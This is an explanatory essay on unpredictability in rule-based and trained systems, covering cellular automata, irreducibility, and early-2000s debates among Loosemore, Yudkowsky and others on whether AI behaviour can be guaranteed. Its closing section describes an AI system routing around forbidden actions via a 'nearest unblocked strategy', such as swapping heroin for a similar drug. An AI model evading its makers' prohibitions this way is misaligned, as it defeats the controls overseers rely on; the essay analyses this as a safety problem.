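# Knarliness: The Unpredictability of Complex Learned Systems

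## What knarliness means and why some systems resist prediction

Knarliness, more often spelled gnarliness, is the quality of a system that follows orderly rules but whose behaviour nobody can predict from those rules by a shortcut. Turbulent streams and some very small computer programs have this quality. The word entered arguments about artificial intelligence in the 2000s, when researchers on internet mailing lists disputed whether anyone could design a thinking machine and guarantee how it would behave. Nobody had such a machine at the time, but researchers can now test their claims on AI systems that get their behaviour mostly from training rather than from rules a programmer wrote.

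### The word

*Gnarly*, also spelled *knarly*, goes back to the Middle English *knar*, a knot or knob, according to Dictionary.com. Surfers later used the adjective for large and dangerous waves. The Oxford English Dictionary's earliest example of that sense is from 1977, but Taylor-Blake (2026), in *Gnarly (surfer slang; slight antedating, 1968)*, found it in a Californian newspaper's surfing column from August 1968. Taylor-Blake also found references from 1968 onward to a southern Californian rock band whose name appears as both the Gnarly Beasts and the Knarly Beasts. The spelling with a k is therefore not a recent mistake, and the Collins English Dictionary lists *knarly* as a headword. Programmers borrowed the word from surfers, and FOLDOC, an online dictionary of computing, defines *gnarly* (1996) as "both obscure and hairy".

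Rudy Rucker, a mathematician and novelist who taught computer science, gave it a narrower meaning. Rucker (1996), in *Gnarled Defined*, a text drawn from his 1993 book on artificial life, noted that some scientists call a system "complex" if it is chaotic without being too disorderly. He preferred "gnarly", and used the noun "gnarliness" for the point at which a heated liquid turns to steam. No single person coined the term. In 2008 Ed Porter, a contributor to a mailing list on artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly the range of human abilities), wrote that relying heavily on self-organisation would probably increase the "gnarliness" of two proposed designs, Novamente and OpenCog. Porter thought that designers could keep it under control, since the human brain manages to.

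### Three kinds of process, four classes of program

Rucker took his idea from Stephen Wolfram, a physicist who in the 1980s began surveying very simple programs called cellular automata. The simplest kind works on a row of cells, each holding a 0 or a 1. All the cells update at once, and each cell's new value depends only on its own current value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can hold eight combinations of 0 and 1. A rule assigns a new value to each combination, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules, which Wolfram numbered from 0 to 255. Printing each new row beneath the last produces a picture of the automaton's history.

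Wolfram writes in *A New Kind of Science* (2002) that late in 1983 he noticed that the pictures fell into four classes. At first he sorted them purely by their general appearance. He then tried a more exact comparison, which Rucker describes in a 2003 review of the book. He started one rule on two random rows that differed in a single cell and watched how far the difference spread. In *Gnarly SF Reality. #1*, Rucker divides processes into the predictable, the gnarly and the random. These line up with Wolfram's classes once class 4 is moved to its natural place between class 2 and class 3.

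| Wolfram's class | What the pattern does | Example | Effect of changing one cell | Rucker's kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dies out or becomes uniform | Rule 254 | Disappears | Predictable |
| 2 | Repeats or nests | Rule 250 | Stays where it is | Predictable |
| 4 | Small structures persist, move about and collide | Rule 110 | Spreads now and then | Gnarly |
| 3 | Looks random | Rule 30 | Spreads one cell further at every step | Random |

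The boundaries between the classes are unclear. Critics objected that the classes had no formal definitions, and Rucker's own sorting is inconsistent. He counts the digits of pi as gnarly in his blog essay, but in *The Lifebox, the Seashell, and the Soul* (Rucker, 2005) he calls them dull and finds no larger pattern in them. Random-looking and gnarly processes are both unpredictable in his technical sense, but gnarly ones have visible structure, which tempts an observer to think that a forecast must be possible. The text of a rule usually doesn't reveal its class either, and Wolfram concedes that in most cases there is little choice but to run the automaton and look.

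### An unknown start and a missing shortcut

A system can be unpredictable for at least five reasons. A tiny error about the starting conditions may grow until the forecast is useless. There may be no faster way to learn what a process will do than to run it. The whole may show regularities that nobody can derive from the parts. The system may be an agent smarter than the person trying to predict it. Or its makers may not know what their training procedure has produced. Any of these can occur without the others, and a remedy for one may not help with another.

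Sensitivity to the start needs only a line of algebra. The map x → 4x(1−x) turns any number between 0 and 1 into another. Beginning from 0.3 it gives 0.84, then 0.5376, 0.9943 and 0.0225. To follow an error through these steps, write x as sin²θ. Then

4x(1−x) = 4 sin²θ cos²θ = sin²(2θ),

and each step does nothing except double the angle. Any error in the angle doubles too. Measured in x itself the growth is uneven (the step from 0.5376 shrinks a small error to less than a third, and the following step almost quadruples it), but in the long run it averages out at a doubling per step. An error of one part in ten billion therefore grows about 2ⁿ-fold in n steps. Since 2³³ is about 8.6 billion, after some 33 steps the error is about as wide as the whole range from 0 to 1, and the forecast is no better than a guess. Better instruments help very little. A thousandfold gain in precision buys ten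 more steps.

Yet an exact formula gives this map's value after any number of steps, without computing the steps in between. After n steps the value is sin²(2ⁿθ), where θ is the starting angle. The map is hard to predict only because the starting value isn't known exactly.

The rule for the automaton called Rule 30, by contrast, fits in one sentence. Each cell copies its left neighbour's value if the cell and its right neighbour are both 0, and otherwise takes the opposite of the left neighbour's value. If the first row is a single 1 among 0s, the starting state is known exactly, and the centre cell runs 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0 over the first seven rows. Wolfram believed that no short formula gives its value in row one billion, but this had not been proved when Rucker reviewed Wolfram's book in 2003. The sequence looks irregular enough that Wolfram used Rule 30 for many years to generate random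 numbers in his company's software.

Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if the only way to learn its outcome is to run it step by step. He contrasts this with chaos theory, which showed that forecasters need the complete initial conditions as well as the rules. Irreducibility implies that someone who has both may still have to do almost as much work as the system does. Rucker defines a computation as predictable if some other computation reaches the same results far faster. For example, long division by 2 reveals whether a number is odd or even, but checking the last digit is quicker, so the division is predictable.

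*Undecidability and Intractability in Theoretical Physics* (Wolfram, 1985) argues that some systems have no general shortcut for predicting their behavior. To skip ahead of a system, a predictor must perform more sophisticated computations than the system does. But some systems can act as universal computers, which means they can carry out any computation if given a suitable starting state. No predictor can be more sophisticated than that, so none can skip ahead of these systems in general. Some automata, including Rule 110, have been proved universal. Wolfram proposes that most complicated processes in nature are universal too, but he supports this with examples and plausibility arguments rather than proof.

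The definition also has a problem, because a machine with more internal states can do many steps at once, so every computation can literally be done faster. Rucker and the physicist Steven Weinberg both raise this point, and Rucker suggests a reply on Wolfram's behalf. A bigger machine only divides the running time by a fixed factor, whereas a true formula changes how that time grows. Finding step one million with a formula takes work proportional to the number's seven digits, not to the million steps. Rucker still found Wolfram's treatment unsatisfying, and the notion is better taken as a well-motivated description than as settled mathematics.

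An irreducible program can still be predicted if its inputs are known. No shortcut can replace running it, but anyone with an exact copy and the inputs it will receive can run the copy first on a faster computer and read off the answer. This doesn't work when the inputs aren't known beforehand, which is normal for any machine that deals with people.

### Wholes, parts and smarter agents

Rucker distinguishes unpredictability from emergence, his term for an interesting overall pattern that the rule gave no reason to expect. In an automaton known as the Vote rule, each point on a screen is black or white and takes the majority colour among the nine points in its neighbourhood, except that it takes the minority colour when the vote is five to four. From a random start, smooth, slowly shifting blobs fill the screen within a few hundred steps. The blobs are emergent, but the Vote rule ends predictably,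 with one colour disappearing.

Calling a system's behaviour emergent can mean that it is very laborious to derive from the parts, or that nobody can derive it at all. Ben Goertzel, who led the Novamente project, used the first meaning. He defined unpredictable emergence as behaviour that the parts determine and that one could in principle work out from them, but only with an extreme amount of computation (quoted in Wilson, 2005, *RE: Is complex emergence necessary for AGI?*). *Loosemore's Collected Writings on SL4* (Loosemore, 2006) uses the second. It describes complex systems, in which many simple elements exchange messages and adapt, and whose joint behaviour shows regularities that nobody can derive from the rules for the elements. Richard Loosemore argued that intelligence itself is like this, which was one side of the dispute of 2005 to 2008. If he is right, more computing power won't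 help researchers derive the whole from its parts, and they have to discover the regularities by observation, as naturalists do.

An agent smarter than its observer is hard to predict for another reason, one that depends on the observer's ability. A clever plan may baffle one observer but be plain to another who is as capable as the planner, whereas the digits that Rule 30 produces are equally out of reach for everyone without a computer to run it. Eliezer Yudkowsky uses the term "Vingean uncertainty" for the position of an observer who cannot foresee what a smarter agent will do but can still predict something about the results.

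### How training fixes a system's behaviour

The fifth predicament, ignorance of what training has produced, comes from how people now build AI. A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic. Numbers representing the input enter the first layer of units. Each unit in the next layer multiplies the values it receives by numbers called weights, sums the results, adds a number of its own, and passes on the total, or zero if the total is negative. The values in the last layer are the output.

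*What's Really Going On in Machine Learning* (Wolfram, 2024) describes how a network with about a hundred adjustable numbers, called weights, learns to reproduce a simple mathematical function. The weights start out random, so the output is useless at first. The training program feeds the network examples, compares each output with the correct value, and averages the squared differences to get the loss. It then changes the weights slightly to lower the loss, and repeats the cycle until the loss stops falling. A large language model goes through the same kind of cycle with billions of weights, and in the first stage of its training the correct value is the next fragment of an existing text.

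The makers write the arithmetic, choose the examples and define the loss, but training sets the weights, which determine what the network does. In this sense the network is a learned system. Training usually includes random choices, so a second run on the same examples gives a different network. The makers can open a file and read every weight, but they have no account of what the weights do together.

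Wolfram shows that even a toy system can lack such an account. He took a grid in which each position follows one of two automaton rules and searched for an arrangement whose pattern, begun from one black cell, would survive for exactly 50 steps. His program repeatedly changed one position at random and kept the change unless it made the result worse. Different runs found different solutions. A person can solve the same puzzle by putting a single instance of the second rule in the right place, but the random search usually finds a complicated arrangement that happens to work. Wolfram infers that trained networks in general lack the kind of mechanism an engineer would recognise. That is a large step from a small grid, but researchers can gather evidence on it by examining real networks.

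Generalisation is how a system behaves on inputs unlike its training examples, which never include everything it will encounter. Wolfram could check this completely in another of his grids. He trained the grid on starting rows with one black cell, where the correct results were 0 and 1, and then ran every possible starting row. The most common result was a meaningless blank, followed by 0 and 1, and then a mixture of the two. The frequency of 0 and 1 showed that the training had clearly affected results well outside the examples. Nobody can run every possible input through a large network, and for many inputs the right output isn't obvious. Wolfram asks, for example, at what point a picture of a cat in a dog suit should start to count as a picture of a dog.

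### Proof and trial

Engineers have two ways to check a program before they rely on it, verification and testing. Both start from a specification, a precise statement of what the program must or must not do. For example, a program that sorts numbers must output the same numbers it was given, with none smaller than the one before it. Verification means proving that the program meets its specification on every input in a stated range. Testing means running it on a sample of inputs and inferring how it will behave on the rest.

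Testing establishes much less than proof, even for trivial programs. A routine that adds two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible pairs of inputs, and a computer that tried a billion pairs a second would need about 585 years to test them all. A proof covers every pair at once. Testers who can't try every input can only estimate how often the system fails. If 3,000 randomly chosen trials produce no failures, they can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about one in a thousand. For a system used a million times a day, that still allows about a thousand failures daily. The estimate also holds only if the trials resemble actual use, and they won't if someone is deliberately looking for the system's weak points.

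We can prove some things about an irreducible system without being able to predict everything it will do. For example, three of Rule 30's eight entries imply that after one billion steps its pattern will have spread exactly one billion cells to either side of the start. We can know this without running the rule or knowing the value of the centre cell at that step. For a learned system, the harder part is often specifying what to prove. Nobody has defined a picture of a cat in terms of the brightness of individual points, and without such a definition we can't state the claim that a network recognises cats precisely enough to prove it.

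In October 2005, supporters of the two outlooks argued on SL4, a mailing list about the future of machine intelligence. Loosemore wrote that "Proofs are for mathematicians" (quoted in Wilson, 2005, *Re: Loosemore's Proposal*). He likened a proof about an AI's behaviour to a proof that no tree could ever evolve with a red smiley face on every leaf. Michael Wilson, who took Yudkowsky's side, replied that the AI designs which allow formal verification would resemble software more than living organisms. Experimenters such as Goertzel held a position between the two and hoped to learn how such systems behave by building them. All of them accepted that a mind might do things its makers had not foreseen, but they disagreed about what its makers must know before they run it.

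## Loosemore's argument that intelligence cannot be derived from its parts

Richard Loosemore's case against provable AI came out of a quarrel on SL4 about probability theory. Eliezer Yudkowsky held that any intelligent system must at least approximate Bayesian inference, the rule for revising probabilities as evidence arrives. He was working towards what he called Friendly AI, a machine whose goals would reliably stay good for people, and he was determined to understand it exactly before building it. In *The Relevance of Complex Systems*, Loosemore (2005) replied that nobody could have that understanding, because a working mind was very probably a system whose overall behaviour cannot be derived from its parts.

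Loosemore developed the argument in a paper, *Complex Systems, Artificial Intelligence and Theoretical Psychology* (2007), and in posts to a mailing list on artificial general intelligence (AGI) in 2007 and 2008. In the paper he called the missing derivation the global-local disconnect. He called the trouble it causes for AI researchers the complex systems problem. Years later he was still referring critics to the paper.

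### Order that nobody can work backwards from

The argument starts with systems of many simple units that exchange messages and adapt. Loosemore wrote that most such systems behave chaotically and others quickly settle into a fixed state. A few do neither and show orderly behaviour on a large scale. Loosemore reserved the capitalised word "Complex" for these few. The same large-scale patterns often appear in systems whose units follow very different rules, and Loosemore held that no form of mathematics would derive the patterns from those rules.

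His usual example was the Game of Life, a cellular automaton that the mathematician John Conway introduced in 1970. Each cell of a square grid is alive or dead and has eight neighbours. A live cell survives if two or three of its neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. These rules produce stable blocks, "gliders" that move diagonally across the grid, and "glider guns" that emit a stream of gliders.

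Some of this is easy to derive. In a two-by-two block, each live cell has three live neighbours, so all four survive. No dead cell beside the block has more than two live neighbours, so none comes to life, and the block lasts forever if undisturbed. But this derivation only checks a pattern that someone has already thought of. Loosemore asserted, without proof, that no procedure could take the rules and produce descriptions of all the regular forms, including glider guns. He relied on a view he attributed to many mathematicians since Gödel, that most possible systems can never be solved exactly.

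In 2007 Loosemore explained that predicting the patterns was only half of what he meant. The other half was the reverse problem, in which Conway starts with a list of patterns he wants and looks for rules that would produce them. One member of the AGI list had insisted that running many simulations and collecting the patterns amounts to explaining them. Loosemore answered that such an explanation would not have helped Conway decide which rules to try. Newton could guess the inverse-square law of gravity from elliptical orbits, and then prove the orbits from the law, because a compact piece of mathematics connects the two. If the orbits had been some bizarre shape produced by exchanges among five million species of particle, he would have had no basis for a guess. Loosemore thought that the designer of a mind is in Conway's position, because the designer knows what behaviour is wanted and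 has to find the parts that produce it.

People have built many things to specification in the Game of Life, including a working general-purpose computer. Wolfram, in *What Can We Learn about Engineering & Innovation from Half a Century of the Game of Life*, describes this engineering as a mixture of human effort and fairly automated search, always toward aims the builders already had. So people can engineer within a system even when it is full of order that can't be derived from its parts. This only partly answers Loosemore, because the builders started with Conway's rules and never had to find their own.

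### Why a mind should be such a system

AI designers typically specify a system's parts, how they interact and how they connect to the outside world, and then expect the whole to think. Loosemore wrote that someone who studies complex systems would see this as a recipe for complexity. He granted that a program which reasons only with concepts supplied by its programmers might be as predictable as any other software. But a mind has to form its own concepts from experience and tie them to things in the world, and in that process its parts adapt and affect one another. A Bayesian design might work well for a while with a few well-structured pieces of knowledge and then gradually stop working. He compared it to covering a gently curved surface with a pattern of flat tiles, which seems to fit as long as one looks at a small patch.

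Loosemore claimed that whenever people put such adaptive mechanisms into a system, it turns out chaotic, dead or complex. A working mind is neither chaotic nor dead, so it must be complex. In complex systems, the behaviour of the whole tends to look very different from the rules for the parts. A machine that was Bayesian both in its smallest mechanisms and as a whole would be a "freak", as he put it the next day. He invited his opponents to build one and show it working.

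The list of three outcomes leaves out a fourth, an adaptive system whose behaviour engineers can foresee well enough to use. In April 2008 Loosemore tried to say which mechanisms exclude it. On his blog he gave four features to look for in a system's components:

- Memory: a component uses stored information about its own past when it decides what to do now.
- Development: the component changes its character over time.
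- Identity: the result of an interaction depends on which individuals take part, as well as on their type. (Any two electrons repel each other in the same way, but a quarrel between two people depends on who they are.)
- Nonlinearity: the functions that describe the component's behaviour are deeply nonlinear, so effects are not in proportion to causes.

Loosemore wrote that these four properties were enough. He said that nobody understood any natural or engineered system that had all four, and that no engineer had ever tried to make an artificial one behave in a way chosen in advance.

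Ed Porter, the list member who had worried about "gnarliness" in Novamente and OpenCog, thought this was plainly false. He couldn't name a counterexample at first, so he asked the list for help and suggested a few research programs, such as SOAR and LIDA, that he believed had all four features and worked roughly as planned. He said several people replied with systems that had been running for years. He later offered his own example, Google's computing operation, which he said has the four features in vast quantity, generally works as designed, and is a type of intelligence. Loosemore then restated the claim so that the features ruled out only the design of a powerful AGI. Porter complained that Loosemore had given no standard for the scale at which the trouble begins.

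The counterexamples seriously weaken Loosemore's argument because of how he collected his evidence. He described it as a census of all the systems that people have called complex, whose mechanisms turn out to be "tangled and nonlinear". But people call a system complex because its behaviour has already baffled them. Such a census can show that baffling systems usually have tangled mechanisms, but not how often systems with tangled mechanisms are baffling. To find that out, one would have to count the search engines as well. Loosemore also conceded, in describing the census, that no fixed set of features always produces complexity, which is hard to reconcile with the statement that four of them suffice.

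But Porter conceded that his working systems had needed some experimentation, and that getting heavily self-organising systems to behave as desired could be a serious problem. These concessions partly support Loosemore's argument, because a team that adjusts a system until it works as intended hasn't derived the whole from the parts.

### Yudkowsky's demand for one prediction

Yudkowsky pressed on a different point. He asked for a single piece of technical understanding, drawn from the theory, that would help anyone guess better than chance about a specific observable outcome. (He called the theory "chaos theory". Loosemore replied that chaos theory is a different subject and has no relevance to AI.)

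Two weeks earlier Phil Goetz, another member of SL4, had given examples of what an answer might look like. He suggested that complex systems theory might predict that the number of goals a mind has at each level of importance follows a power law, with a few very important goals and many minor ones. It might also predict a critical number of available actions, above which behaviour spreads to more and more situations instead of settling down. And it might predict two critical values for the ratio between trying new hypotheses and using confirmed ones, the first separating static minds from dynamic ones and the second separating dynamic minds from unstable ones. Yudkowsky called these the first interesting, falsifiable things he had heard anyone say about the theory and intelligence, and asked whether Goetz had made them up on the spot, which he had.

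However, he had modelled them on real results. In sandpile avalanches and earthquakes, the number of events of size *s* follows the formula *k*/*s*ᶜ, where *k* and *c* are constants, so small events are common and huge ones are rare but possible. On a large square grid whose points are filled at random, a connected cluster of unlimited size first appears when about 59.3% of the points are filled. (Goetz gave this figure for a grid where each point has eight neighbours, but it is the figure for a grid where each has four.) He admitted that he had no good reason to expect a power law for goals, and thought one more likely for the number of inferences involved in planning for a goal. The theory had exact results about grids and sandpiles, but nobody in the exchange could apply any of them to a mind.

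Loosemore refused the demand, saying that he was attacking a whole approach and had no rival equation to offer. Yudkowsky had undertaken to show how an ideal Bayesian reasoner with infinite computing power would deal with any subtlety of intelligence that Loosemore could name. Loosemore compared this to a Ptolemaic astronomer promising to account for any motion of the planets by adding more epicycles, the small circles that carried planets around on larger ones. He likened himself to Copernicus, whose system at first explained nothing that Ptolemy's couldn't and needed at least as many circles. Yudkowsky answered that ellipses are better than epicycles because they are simpler. He added that even if the ellipses took too much computation to calculate, astronomers would still have to know about them to choose good approximations. This is a fair defence of the Bayesian ideal as a standard,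 but it doesn't show that parts modelled on the ideal will produce it when combined.

The comparison with Copernicus also works against Loosemore. Later astronomers eventually settled that argument by deriving and predicting the orbits, as his own example of Newton illustrates. If Loosemore is right, no equation connects the parts of a mind with the whole, so he couldn't have met the demand. This excuses him, but it leaves designers with a warning and no way to tell which of their mechanisms to worry about. Wilson reported later that September that nobody had yet answered Yudkowsky with a real example. *Complex systems research as a field (and its relevance to AI Alignment)*, an online discussion from after the SL4 years, opens with a similar complaint from a sceptic who had spent a lot of time on work from the Santa Fe Institute, the field's best-known centre, and concluded that its researchers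 weren't really saying anything.

### The inexplicable one per cent

By 2008 Loosemore believed that his critics had misunderstood how complexity would cause damage, and he made up an example for the AGI list. In it, evolution has built nervous systems out of "concept-builder" units that are locked in a permanent battle with each other. Most are asleep at any given moment. Some produce offspring, and some become obsessed with whatever a small cluster of other units is doing.

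An observer who looked into this system would find much of it sensible. People can do this to a limited extent by introspection. The units would seem to stand for concepts such as *chair*, *upside-down* and *desperation*, and when units had offspring, two old ideas would seem to combine into a new one. An engineer would be tempted to build a tidy version, in which every unit had a precise meaning and new concepts formed by clear rules, and to regard everything left out as noise.

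In Loosemore's story, the noise keeps the system going. Its intelligence depends on a balance among competing units, much as an ecosystem depends on competition among species, and it collapses if some of the odd mechanisms are removed. He stressed that the odd part could be small. The system might be 99% understandable, with 1% that serves no apparent purpose. But an engineer who had built the 99% could not work out what the missing mechanisms look like from what they have to achieve, and would be left searching through every possible mechanism. There might even be no addition that would make the tidy version work as well as the original.

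If minds are like this, a builder has three choices. The first is to build the tidy version and hope it works, but it never will. The second is to build the tidy version and then search for the missing ingredient. Loosemore thought this could conceivably succeed but might take a planet-sized computer and as long as evolution took. The third is to copy the human cognitive system as closely as possible and adjust the details, since evolution has already done the hard part. He placed most AI researchers in the first group and Ben Goertzel in the second, and his own proposals belong to the third.

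John Rose, the list member Loosemore was answering, wasn't convinced by the third choice. He pointed out that a monkey's brain is already close to a human one, and asked how close a copy had to be. The example makes this problem worse than Rose noticed, because nobody can check whether a copy includes the crucial 1% if nobody can recognise it. Rose also thought that engineers could shorten the search, because they have tools and collective knowledge that evolution lacked. Loosemore had written that even a billionth of evolution's effort would take for ever, but he had no estimate of how long the search was. A billionth of the roughly 600 million years that animals have had nervous systems is about seven months.

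Loosemore said explicitly that his argument described a risk. He did not claim that every intelligent system is definitely complex, or that complexity would certainly be fatal to a project. He asked how likely the problem was and what would happen if researchers ignored it, and he concluded that they should assume the worst. When he reprinted his SL4 posts in 2006, he added that a full Bayesian machine might turn out not to be complex, which he would find extraordinarily interesting. Elsewhere he was much less cautious, as when he wrote that "guarantees are impossible."

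Loosemore was concerned about the risk that researchers would never manage to build a mind, whereas Yudkowsky's side feared a mind that worked but had the wrong goals. Loosemore also thought nobody would ever be able to measure the risk he described, so the case for assuming the worst depends on how much weight one gives his census of other complex systems.

### Method or computation

In March 2008 a blogger who found much of the 2007 paper persuasive gave the argument a different basis. A planning program has to search through an enormous number of possible plans. If its programmers could work out in advance which plan it would choose, they wouldn't need the program. Planning is therefore computationally irreducible, and the gap between the rules and the result comes from doing AI in a logical way, so it can't be a reason to stop doing AI that way. The blogger conceded to Loosemore that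 hard problems call for approximations, that good ones rarely follow from the statement of the problem, and that people may have to discover them by experiment.

Loosemore thanked the blogger but rejected the reading that intelligence is complex *because* some tasks are hard to compute. He was talking about the low-level mechanisms that become part of every proposal for a mind, whatever its task, as soon as the designers explain how it will learn. He didn't want to defend the step from hard tasks to complexity, because critics could make the obvious reply that planning programs keep getting better. His conclusion about how researchers should work was that a design can do well in narrow tests even if no amount of extension would lead from it to human-level intelligence, and its designers would see no sign of this.

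A commenter on the same blog asked why AI should be different from other software, which programmers make reliable even though it has been known since Turing that there is no general way to predict what a program will do by analysing its text. Part of the answer is that programmers choose components they can check separately and limit how those components affect one another. Loosemore claimed that the components of a mind won't allow this. But programmers also run large systems, see what goes wrong and fix it. Loosemore's only reason to think this would fail for minds was that the missing mechanisms are impossible to find by adjustment, so his whole case depends heavily on that claim.

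### From "underivable" to "no guarantee"

Loosemore wrote that a corollary of his argument is that nobody can guarantee a friendly AI. If working minds are complex, nobody can derive what they will do, so looking for absolute guarantees is a waste of time. He did not rule out weaker signs of friendliness.

Loosemore's opponents accepted more of his argument than the tone of the exchange suggests. Wilson agreed that the brain is a complex system and that someone with enough computing power, neuroscience or luck could build an AI by relying on emergence. He expected such an AI to be hostile to human goals, so he concluded that people should build a different kind of machine. Both men believed that no one could guarantee how a mind would behave if it were a complex system, but they disagreed about whether a mind has to be one.

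The corollary also requires that friendliness depend on the part of the system that defies analysis, which Loosemore asserted but did not argue for. It may well be true, since friendliness concerns what the machine does in every situation it will ever meet. But some properties of an unpredictable system are easy to prove, as with the edges of Rule 30's pattern. In the Game of Life, no influence can travel faster than one cell per step, whatever the pattern. A guarantee needs only a proof of the right property, which is why Wilson asked only for limits on a machine's goals.

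### The forecast

Loosemore ended his answer to the blogger by predicting what would happen if the complex systems problem was real and researchers ignored it. They would never come across clear evidence of the problem, he wrote, because they could always tell themselves that they hadn't done enough work. They would start new approaches and abandon them. They would make small advances in particular areas without joining them together, and they would never make much progress on general learning. He added that the previous fifty years of AI had looked exactly like this.

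Those fifty years are weak evidence, because slow computers, scarce data or plain difficulty would have produced the same record. Loosemore did make a real prediction about the following years, but it failed. Researchers went on training neural networks by back-propagation, a way of calculating how each weight affects the loss. *The Complex Cognitive Systems Manifesto* (Loosemore, 2013) lists the best-known paper on the method, from 1986, among its references. With far more data and computing power, the same basic method came to handle images, speech and translation. Single language models trained with it now hold conversations, write working software and do original mathematics, so the separate areas did join up. In October 2005 Wilson had objected that Loosemore's experimental programme wasn't new. People had tried thousands of connectionist systems (networks of simple units) over two decades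 without getting it right, Wilson said, though one of those lines of work later succeeded.

The search succeeded because it was guided. A network with only a thousand weights, each limited to two values, would have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible combinations, a 302-digit number and far too many to try one by one. Back-propagation instead calculates, for every weight at once, the direction in which a small change would lower the loss. This takes only a few times as much computation as running the network, however many weights there are. Loosemore had said that there would be no relationship at all between what a missing mechanism must do and what it looks like. Trained networks do have such a relationship, because a slightly different weight usually gives a slightly different output. It is enough to guide training, though it only indicates the next small adjustment and not what the weights will eventually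 do together. Loosemore's argument most needed support on this point, and here his favourite example, the Game of Life, was misleading. It has no comparable relationship, since a cell is either alive or dead and changing one will often destroy a whole structure.

A defender of Loosemore could fairly cite trained networks as support for his 2005 attack on hand-built logical designs, because the networks' builders stopped trying to derive the parts from the desired behaviour and let a trial-and-error procedure find them. The 2007 paper called for systematic experiments on how local mechanisms relate to overall performance, and much of machine learning now works roughly that way. But his forecast was aimed at the habit of taking a design that works in narrow circumstances and then enlarging and adjusting it, and that habit produced language models. Building them also didn't require copying the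 human mind closely, the only one of the three choices he thought practical.

Loosemore's prediction about explanation has held up better. He expected working minds to contain mechanisms that nobody could have deduced beforehand and whose success nobody would ever be able to explain. The builders of a large language model can't say in general why it works as well as it does. Nothing in the arithmetic of a single unit resembles the reasoning of the whole model, and Loosemore said complex systems always show this mismatch between local and global behaviour. The builders' present ignorance can't establish that nobody will ever explain such mechanisms, but it does mean they have no proof of how their systems will behave, as he said in 2005 would be true of any working mind.

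## Yudkowsky's argument that a smarter system's actions cannot be foreseen

Yudkowsky agreed with Loosemore that the makers of a mind could not foresee everything it would do, but for a different reason. He argued that a system that chooses actions better than its makers do will choose some they would never have thought of, even if its mechanisms are simple. In 2008 he thought a guarantee was still possible, because someone who knows what a system is trying to achieve can often predict the result without predicting the steps. By 2025 engineers were training powerful systems whose goals nobody had written, and Yudkowsky was using the same argument to urge a halt.

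### Unknown moves and a known winner

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Belief in Intelligence*, imagines a chess game between Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, and a lesser grandmaster, Mr. G. Yudkowsky plays too badly to tell the two apart by their moves, and in any given position he would guess the same next move for either man. He concludes that believing Kasparov is the better player means predicting that the game will end in a position where Kasparov has won.

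Yudkowsky also gives the example of a friend driving him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He can't predict which way the car will turn at each junction, but he is sure they will arrive, and he would be just as sure if they had set out from a different house. He only needs to know that the friend wants him to catch the flight, plans competently and knows the city.

An amateur playing Kasparov can predict the result much more confidently than the sequence of moves. If the amateur has a one-in-five chance of guessing each of Kasparov's moves, the chance of guessing 40 in a row is 0.2⁴⁰, or about one in 10²⁸. The amateur could still reasonably be 99% sure of losing.

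Yudkowsky argues in *Expected Creative Surprises* that he cannot always predict a stronger opponent's moves. If he could, he could play those moves himself and would be at least as strong as the opponent.

To separate this kind of uncertainty from noise, Yudkowsky imagines writing down, for every position, the probability he gives to each move Kasparov might make. A computer then picks moves at random with those probabilities, so his forecast for each turn is the same whether he is playing the computer or Kasparov. But he would lose badly to Kasparov and easily beat the computer, because it would only occasionally play even the best move he can see himself.

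This is odd, because the moves settle the result. The probability of a complete game is the product of the probabilities of its moves, each given the moves before it:

P(game) = P(m₁) × P(m₂ | m₁) × P(m₃ | m₁, m₂) × …

The probability that the opponent wins is the sum of P(game) over all the games he wins. This sum is the same for Kasparov and for the computer, since the forecasts for their moves are the same, but there are far too many games for anyone to compute it. Yudkowsky instead bases his confidence in Kasparov on Kasparov's record and on knowing that Kasparov wants to win. Strictly speaking, Yudkowsky's forecasts of the moves contradict his forecast of the result, and he is right to trust the forecast of the result.

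A surprising move also means different things in the two games. *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what their makers intend), illustrates this with Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Kasparov in 1997. If Deep Blue plays a move that its opponent thought unlikely, he has probably missed something, because the program must have rated that move above all the ones he expected, whereas a surprising move from a randomised player is probably a blunder.

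Readers of the two essays objected that unpredictable actions can have predictable results without any intelligence. An opponent who moves at random is unpredictable too, and will certainly lose. A pinball takes an unpredictable path and ends up in the hole. Another reader answered that the probabilities at each bounce are enough to prove where the ball will finish, whereas the probabilities of each Kasparov move aren't enough to prove that he will win. A thermostat set to 20°C is a harder case. Nobody can say when it will switch the heating on, but everyone can predict the temperature, because the thermostat does whatever will bring the room to 20°C. This has the same structure as the airport drive and involves no superior mind. But the thermostat's owner could predict the switching if she knew the weather and how many guests were coming. Kasparov's opponent can see the whole board and still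 can't predict his moves, and they become harder to predict as the gap in ability grows.

### Strategies missing from the observer's list

Vingean uncertainty is named after Vernor Vinge, a science-fiction writer who once tried to write about a human with amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected the story and told him that nobody could write it. According to *Vingean uncertainty*, an observer facing a sufficiently intelligent program becomes less confident about its exact actions and more confident about their outcome. People can therefore know something about a smarter mind, and can even infer its goals from its results. Arbital's fuller text of *Vingean uncertainty* notes that if everything an agent has done so far led to something easy to describe, that is probably what it wants, and its next actions will probably lead there too.

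Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, calls an agent cognitively uncontainable in a domain if people can't think of all its possible strategies or say precisely what it can and can't do there. A strong chess program is uncontainable for a novice on the board, but the novice knows it won't reach out and knock the board over. An agent can also be uncontainable without being smarter, if it searches among options that people rarely consider. In the strong form, people wouldn't recognise a winning strategy even if they saw it beforehand. Someone in the eleventh century would understand cooling a house with river water, but wouldn't see from a sketch how an air conditioner could cool it, because he wouldn't know the physics that makes it work.

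Yudkowsky concludes that makers can't keep such an agent safe by listing bad actions and blocking them. Suppose the agent judges one action best, and its makers add a penalty to rule out that action and everything like it. According to Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, the next-best action may be the one most similar to the first that doesn't trigger the penalty. For example, if a system meant to make people happy decides to give them heroin and its makers forbid heroin, it will probably find another drug or trick that has much the same effect.

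When a system searches for the highest-scoring option, the share of harmful options that a list forbids is a poor measure of the remaining risk. Even if the list covers 99.9% of them, the system will choose one that the list missed whenever it scores highest among the options still allowed. If the system chose at random, the risk would be one in a thousand.

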